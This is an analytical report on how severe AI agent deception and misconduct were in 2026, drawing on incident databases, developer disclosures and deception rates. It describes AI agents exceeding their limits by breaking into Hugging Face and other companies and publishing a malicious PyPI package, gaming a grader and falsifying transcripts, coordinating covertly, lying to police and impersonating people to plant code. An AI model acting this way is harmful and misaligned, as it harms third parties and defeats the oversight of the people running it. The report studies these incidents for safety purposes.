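It also doesn't show which incidents never reached the model. A post without a transcript was supposed to score 0, and people who work under confidentiality agreements often cannot post one. A firm that lost a customer database to a lying agent has more reason to keep quiet than a hobbyist who lost an afternoon. People also can't report deceptions they don't notice, so successful ones are missing. Both gaps probably affect serious incidents more than trivial ones, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues also expect dramatic behaviour to attract more reports, which would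 have the opposite effect.

### The scores

The 698 incidents have the following scores:

| Score | Incidents | Ratio to the score below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | – |
| 6 | 152 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 29 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

If the score measured an amount of damage, this would look like a thin tail. The ratio of each count to the previous one shrinks as the score rises, whereas it would stay constant in an exponential distribution, so the counts fall faster than exponentially.

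However, the score defined in the prompt mainly measures the "overall strength and credibility of the evidence" that a deceptive or disobedient act took place, so a well-documented minor incident scores higher than a dramatic claim without proof. Severity also affects the score, since a 6 indicates strong evidence of behaviour with limited scope and an 8 can indicate more severe behaviour than a 7. A higher score may therefore reflect stronger evidence, a more severe act, or both.

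The prompt also built the decline into the scores. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt, treat scores of 7 or more as uncommon, and keep 9 for cases that "should be extremely rare". A rater following these instructions will give few high scores, whatever the incidents are like. The last ratio is also fragile because it depends on a single incident. If the model had given an 8 to four of the incidents it scored 7, the ratio would be 5/25, or 0.20, in line with the previous ratio.

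Even if the score measured only harm, the shape of the tail would depend on how much harm each point represents. If each point adds $10,000, the tail is thin. If each point multiplies the damage by ten, a ratio of 0.29 corresponds to a tail exponent α of about 0.5, which is extremely heavy, and the next two ratios correspond to about 0.7 and 1.5. Either a power law with a cap or a rubric that discourages high scores would be expected to produce a tail that starts heavy and then steepens.

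The only incident to score 8 shows that the score follows harm only loosely. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack.

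Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider this serious because the agent took several steps to pressure a person into giving up control over widely used software. That fairly describes how severe the behaviour was, but the harm was an attack on one man's reputation, and the pressure did not get the code accepted. It also isn't clear that the case counts as deception, since the agent attacked Shambaugh openly and the reported facts do not show that it knew its accusations were false.

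The study also used the same prompt to collect a better measure, a separate harm score ranging from 0 for no adverse consequences to 6 for global and irrecoverable ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report how these scores were distributed. The prompt defines seven levels, but its answer format offers only five: "none", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". This mismatch would affect the top of the distribution, because any catastrophe would have to be recorded as "very high".

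### The harms behind the scores

Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe was limited, minor or easy to reverse. They attribute this to where agents work at present. An agent that breaks code usually does so in a system with backups and a history of earlier versions. They warn that the pattern may not last as agents gain access to more valuable systems. The exceptions include these:

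- Claude Code, a coding agent, ran a command that deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions.
- Google's coding agent Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's whole D: drive, with years of photographs and client work.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny amount. The token's price then fell by 60%.
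- Kiro, an agent that Amazon's cloud business used internally, decided to delete and rebuild a software environment and caused a 13-hour outage.

The study also mentions a lawsuit over a murder-suicide. The suit alleges that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs. If the allegation is true, this is by far the worst harm in the study.

Only one of these harms has a monetary value, and accounts of another differ on how large it was. Shaffer Shane and colleagues refer to an outage of "AWS infrastructure", which could mean that thousands of businesses went offline. Atherton lists the same event as an outage in mainland China of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their spending. A rater would probably score the first account at least one severity level higher than the second.

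More fundamentally, these may not be cases of deception at all. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the more severe harms are hard to verify as scheming and might be better explained by misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences. The individual cases support this. The description of the infrastructure case mentions no false report. Antigravity misunderstood its user. In the treasury case, the stranger deceived the agent. The murder-suicide is less clear, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues doubt whether the chatbot understood that it was doing anything wrong.

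This is hard to reconcile with the study's own threshold for including an incident, a score of 5, which is supposed to mean that scheming is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The infrastructure and D: drive deletions met that threshold, even though an ordinary error explains both quite well. Some of the 698 incidents are therefore probably accidents, apparently including several of the most harmful ones.

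The clearer deceptions did less damage. One agent twice assured a user that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept them in its working memory, and the user lost them. Another wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released it, deleted files in the process and then told the user that the approval had come from them. A third invented profits, win rates and other results for a test of a trading strategy on past data, and later said it had done so to sound authoritative. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. The harm in these cases was wasted time and some lost files.

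In this record, the incidents that did the most harm are mostly not the ones with the clearest deception. This may mean that deception has not been very harmful so far. An agent can destroy a database with a single mistaken command, whereas a lie does damage only if someone acts on it or fails to act in time. But the record may also understate the danger. The user who was given invented trading results caught the agent, so the case appears as a harmless fabrication. Someone who believed the same results might have invested heavily, lost the money, blamed the market and never posted the transcript.

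### The rise in numbers

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Discussion grew much more slowly, with a 1.7-fold increase in the number of posts that passed the first screening. Several new coding models and a popular agent framework, OpenClaw, came out during the five months of the study. The researchers consider more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people report all plausible causes, but their data cannot separate them.

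More incidents make a very large one more likely, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. The size of this effect depends on the distribution's tail. In the earlier example, losses start at $1,000 and have a median of $4,000. With five times as many incidents, the typical largest loss rises by about $7,000 if losses are exponential, but becomes about 25 times as large if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and no cap low enough to limit it.

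The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), relaying findings the observatory gave to the Guardian, reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, and more than 1,600 so far that year. Some agents had allegedly imitated their users' writing style to grant themselves permission. July's total, a record according to the headline, is close to the 319 that the original study found in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the observatory changed its counting method, the numbers must have fallen in the spring and then recovered, so the fivefold rise of the first months did not continue at that pace.

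Most of the new incidents still caused no significant harm, but the researchers saw a growing proportion with more severe signs of deception and of behaviour that conflicted with what users wanted. This is evidence that behavioural severity is rising, which could be an early warning of greater harm. The increase could also mean that people have become better at recognising deception or have stopped posting milder cases.

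The observatory still relies on what people choose to post on X, and its researchers acknowledge that these posts give only a partial picture. They want AI companies to monitor their own systems and disclose serious incidents, because the companies have complete logs of events that customers may never notice.

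## Severity in disclosures by AI developers and evaluators

Complete logs also let AI companies calculate how often a behaviour occurs per unit of use. No such rate can be calculated for the 698 incidents researchers found on X, because nobody knows how many conversations those posts came from. Searches of company logs can also turn up cases that did no visible harm. In 2026 Anthropic learned that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during four security tests. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes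 another review, which found models taking advantage of badly configured test environments without compromising anything outside them, cases that no journalist or user could have recorded.

A company can still miss incidents in its own logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents, because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

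### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's catalogue covers incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It listed 44 of them as of June 2026, from three kinds of source:

- Public documents supplied 24. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 occurred in real use.
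- METR's own capability tests supplied 18. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in those tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- Companies shared the other 2 anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the catalogue avoids much of the complaint about contrived scenarios.

The grades for overreach and deception each have four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard it would be for a human to achieve the same thing and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

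Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents if someone had applied it.

These grades measure behavioural severity and don't estimate damage. The two can differ, as in two cases that OpenAI found in a simulation based on its internal traffic. In one, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, deleted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In the other, it changed a research draft to say, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. The false entry was more deceptive than the deletion but probably did less damage.

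METR grades incidents this way because it wants to know whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. After studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also judged that keeping one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed. The catalogue therefore shows how close agents have come to one route to a very large harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often losses exceed a given size.

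The absence of erased logs is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR and the companies found these incidents largely by reading transcripts. An agent that had effectively erased its transcript would have left little to find. The catalogue also predates the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Of the 44 cases of overreach, 25 (57%) also involved deception, but these are only the cases that somebody thought worth describing, so they don't show that 57% of overreaching agents deceive. A company that publishes 21 detailed cases will also fill more of the catalogue than one that publishes 3, so Anthropic's large share doesn't mean that its models behave worse than others.

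### Rates and their denominators

The rates that developers and outside researchers have published differ by a factor of more than 200,000:

| Model | Behaviour | Rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% of completions | Monitoring |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Getting around a restriction | under 0.01% of completions | Monitoring |
| Several coding agents | Severe overselling of results | 1.8% of sessions | Real coding work |
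| gpt-5-thinking | Response flagged as deceptive | 2.1% of responses | Conversations representative of real use |
| o3 | Response flagged as deceptive | 4.8% of responses | Conversations representative of real use |
| gpt-5-thinking | Deception about a blocked coding task | 17% of responses | Test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Action beyond the scope of the test | 21% of runs (9 of 43) | Test |
| o3 | Deception about a blocked coding task | 47% of responses | Test |

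The figures for OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking come from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, notes on Anthropic's system card for that model. The rate for coding agents comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also reports severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the counts.

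Most of the variation reflects differences in what people measured. The test rates are high because the testers created conditions that made misbehaviour likely. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access, and checked whether they admitted it. In another test, it asked questions about images it had removed, and o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. The UK institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models have. These results show what a model does when honesty or restraint would mean failing the task. Estimating a rate for ordinary use from them would require knowing how often users put models in that position.

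Models can fail far more often on hard tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that four models produced harassing content in 18% to 29% of cases on a set of difficult prompts, but it estimates that under 0.05% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs in ordinary use contain harassment. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

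Units also matter. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one session. If an agent gets around a restriction in 0.01% of its completions and a session takes 200 completions, about 2% of sessions will include such an act. So although Anthropic's figure for restrictions is nearly 200 times smaller than the rates for coding sessions, the behaviour could be about as common.

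The same conversion raises the rate of clearly dishonest behaviour only to about 0.04% of sessions, far below the 1.8% for severe overselling. The rest of the gap may come from definitions, since a monitor that counts only clear dishonesty won't flag an agent that exaggerates how well its program works. The models and tasks also differed, so the figures don't establish that Anthropic's model was more honest than the coding agents.

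A denominator can also include cases in which the behaviour was impossible. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, which a model needs to break into an outside computer. Anthropic's first search covered security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the rate there was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more useful for predicting what will happen as more agents get internet access, although it comes from models that were instructed to attack something.

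### Deception in OpenAI's production traffic

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the written reasoning of o3 and a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The 4.8% and 2.1% in the table come from this monitoring.

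The monitor makes mistakes. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of those it flagged were deceptive and that it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. However, the first of these percentages depends on how common deception was in that set. Suppose it was 5%. The monitor would then wrongly flag about 1.04% of honest responses, and the true rate p for gpt-5-thinking would satisfy

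0.021 = 0.84p + 0.0104(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 1.3%. The same correction for o3 gives about 4.5%. On these assumptions, gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 by more than the raw figures suggest, but about half of the responses flagged for gpt-5-thinking were false alarms ("false" in the sense that the monitor was wrong about them).

Neither the raw rate nor the corrected one measures severity. OpenAI says the flagged cases range from relatively minor to more concerning. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, the model decided to omit citations its instructions required, often because there were no relevant sources. The headline rate counts such a response the same as a false claim to have finished a job.

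A falling rate does not guarantee less harm either. The flagged rate fell by a factor of 2.3 between the two models, but the number of deceptive responses would still have risen if use had grown by more than that. If the severity of deception has a heavy tail, a few responses account for most of the harm, and their severity could change without visibly affecting the rate.

OpenAI has since replaced both models several times. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeated the deception measurements and added two behaviours that OpenAI says it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources. OpenAI's September 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol gave, including in high-severity scenarios. These were responses to harmful requests from people, so the improvement concerns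 misuse more than deception by the model.

OpenAI tests unreleased models by removing the original answer from a past user conversation and having the new model write another. This gives a realistic estimate, before release, of how often the model would deceive users. But no user reads or relies on the new answer, so the method can't measure harm.

### The invented police tip

Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026 includes a case in which an AI system lied to the police but did almost no damage. The company had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, then filled in and submitted the page's form for sending tips to the police.

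Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which includes the line "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

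This incident fits the working definition of deception fairly well. The model had no memory of being in Philadelphia but told the police that it did, and the falsehood completed the task it had set itself. It is less clear that the model meant anyone to believe the tip. It may have treated the form as an exercise and filled it with plausible text, much as a programmer types a made-up name to test a website.

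The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

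The model's restraint did little to keep the harm low in this case. If the tip had named a real person and passed the spam filter, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned someone innocent. The same act could have caused very different amounts of harm, depending on the content of one text box and on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

The other cases in the disclosure are mostly less deceptive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

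- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company judges that the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

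The break-ins, like the tip, were discovered late. Anthropic reports that it began reviewing transcripts for them on 23 July 2026, and that the earliest of the three it first disclosed dated from April. It found the fourth in August, and that one dated from January. With delays of roughly three to seven months, the record as of December 2026 is probably missing incidents from the autumn. Few recorded incidents in the final months would therefore be weak evidence that incidents had become less frequent or less severe.

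### Selection by the companies

Most of the cases that developers have disclosed did little harm, and few involved an agent hiding what it had done. Anthropic says that even in the four break-ins, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But the companies decide which transcripts to search, which cases to publish and how to describe them.

AI developers have changed what they publish. In September 2025, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company had not seen consequential scheming in its production traffic, only "petty forms of deception", as quoted in Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025). A typical example was ChatGPT falsely claiming to have successfully built a website. A year later, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, including attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data.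 It also promised to disclose such cases more systematically under a framework covering unauthorised actions, evasion of oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

The six cases do not contradict Zaremba, because they all occurred in training or evaluation and he was talking about real use. They also do not show how much behaviour worsened in between, since a company that starts to publish systematically will report more cases even if its models behave as before. The setting may also keep the recorded harm low, because a model in training usually has less to damage than one working on a customer's files. However, the break-ins show that test environments can have openings nobody knew about.

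Selection could bias the record in either direction. Researchers tend to write up striking behaviour, as METR did when it chose 18 cases from more than 100, which makes the typical case look more severe than it is. Companies facing lawsuits or regulators have a reason not to disclose serious incidents, which would hide the largest harms. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

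Outside access reduces this problem. Anthropic shared transcripts of its break-ins with METR, and the UK institute published its own account of the Mythos 5 test. Outsiders still can't check every judgement about harm. In the October disclosure, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but readers still have to rely on the company's own assessment that the impact was minimal.

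Even a developer that disclosed everything would have trouble measuring harm, because its logs record what the model did but usually not what happened afterwards. If an agent tells a customer that a backup succeeded when it failed, the false statement is in the developer's transcript. The loss may come months later, when the customer needs the backup, and the developer may never hear of it.

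## The most severe incidents of 2026

In July 2026, three organisations learned that AI agents under test had attacked real people and companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If severity is heavy-tailed, misjudging one of these incidents distorts an estimate of the tail more than misjudging hundreds of small ones.

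All the agents were taking cybersecurity tests. They had instructions to break into something, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from doing so. These cases are therefore better evidence of how severe an incident can get than of how often one happens in ordinary use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to have no access to the internet or the other agents. But the agents could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet.

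Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. An agent stuck on one such task found that it could leave messages for other agents in the names of folders on the package service, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that had used the board by 13 July and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

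The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also used an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. OpenAI had granted none of this access, so the harm went beyond the limits it had set.

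The agents mainly tried to deceive a grading program. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They then used the message board largely to work on fooling this grader, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

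To fool the grader, some agents developed ways to falsify their transcripts, which would show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small and obvious trials. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The 7% applies mainly to agents that used the message board, which most agents never found. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 96 would be under 0.5% of them.

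OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts that the investigators read, though OpenAI and the investigators may be describing different logs or different attempts. Either way, the agents did not hide the falsification completely, because the transcripts recorded the commands they needed to set it up.

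The agents rarely tried to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, but rarely, and only weakly, about hiding from humans. The strongest examples were misleading labels, as when an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. None of the agents reported the attack, which was a serious failure but, given their reasons, not deception. Between three and six considered alerting a human but didn't, mainly because they did not see it as their task or saw no easy way to do it.

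One agent did propose sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

The damage is hard to quantify. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to OpenAI's report, six weeks later, the agents took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Agents also copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

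Neither account gives a monetary loss. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, but this was not an estimate of the damage. OpenAI itself may have suffered the largest loss. It rebuilt research systems, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. The incident's severity depends heavily on whether such losses count, since weeks of delay at a leading AI company could easily be worth more than everything the agents took.

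Luck helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until 20 July, after an alert about agents that had taken control of a cluster in its own research network.

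OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

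The outcome could have been much worse, because some agents had the means to destroy things. One noticed that a key it held could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, and decided on ethical grounds not to use it that way, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026), found that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. This may have been restraint, but an attacker can also use simulated commands to check whether the real ones would work. The agents were looking for information about a grader, which they would not have gained by deleting servers. If their task had given them a reason to delete something, ethical doubts might not have stopped them. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and over 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the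 attack joined in.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best evidence about the agents' motives, but it covers little of the harm. Its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had six days on site and no access to the main model.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They may also have missed falsification subtler than the trials they found.

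The investigators were not fully independent either. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

### False identities in a British test

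Two weeks after one of OpenAI's agents vetoed a polite email, an agent in AISI's test went much further in manipulating people. AISI had given agents more access than OpenAI had. It asked them to break into a simulated network, but deliberately left them connected to the open internet to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI does not treat the 19 as separate incidents, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

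That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and submitted the code as a proposed change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the change looked like an ordinary bug fix, and that a second account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for it. The agent targeted two real developers because coincidental keyword matches led it to mistake them for part of the exercise.

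When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent described the malicious code as an accidental leftover from development, then used a second identity to present this explanation as independently verified. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This is clearer deception than anything in the Hugging Face attack, because the agent had planted the code itself and its false explanation served to get the code accepted.

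AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the challenge had no legitimate solution, and AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

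The deception failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code. Another GitHub user noticed one of the agent's posts and tested its code in a container, an isolated environment for running software. According to Chaos Labs, the agent briefly gained full control inside the container and looked for login details, but found none.

AISI stopped the agent on 28 July after an alert about data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Ending a single run would not have been enough, because one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later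 agents found and used what it had left.

A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, which could then have reached anyone who installed the project's next version. The size of the loss would have depended mostly on how many people use the project, and very little on how well the agent lied. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding, that stopping them depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

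### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to break out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left the connection live. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, so it had not been granted access to any outside system, but it could reach every poorly protected system on the internet. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

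The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes.
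- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The fictional company's instructions told employees to install a package that did not exist, and Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name on PyPI. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware.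 The hidden code sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package. Its name came from a fictional company's instructions, so few people would have had a reason to install it. A package that imitated a popular one could have reached many more systems in the same hour.

The internal research model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. None of the four Opus 4.7 runs stopped because the target was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in the first incidents it disclosed, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

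Anthropic's account of the incidents became more serious over time. In July, it mentioned access to several hundred rows of one company's data, did not mention any deleted records, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In its later assessment, Anthropic added the deletions and concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Hugging Face's first statement also gave less detail about the private data taken than OpenAI's later report did. A database that scores incidents from early news coverage may therefore underrate the largest ones.

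Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments with Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic still judges that the models stayed within a narrow scope. They kept working on their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Their reasoning is harder to judge. An analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggests that it was sometimes less confident than its written statements implied. When researchers questioned it later, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no one outside would see the answer.

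Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a new monitoring program that Anthropic ran on the transcript. The program missed the incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. Under the definition that Summerfield and colleagues prefer, this would be deception if the model internally represented the situation accurately while writing a false account of it, but the evidence is too weak to establish that it did.

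The conclusion that nothing worse happened depends on Anthropic's scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is a weak check of its accuracy. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic also does not list customers' conversations among the material it searched. Other developers have had cases too, and Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

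Anthropic also tested whether newer models would repeat what Mythos 5 had done. It simulated a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict how they would treat a real target.

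The drop from 80% to 30% is also a drop in frequency, and the harmful runs that remain could be just as severe. But fewer incidents make a very large one less likely. In the earlier Pareto example with α = 0.5 and no cap low enough to matter, cutting the number of incidents to three eighths reduces the typical largest loss to about a seventh. A developer that ran the newer models three times as often would lose this benefit.

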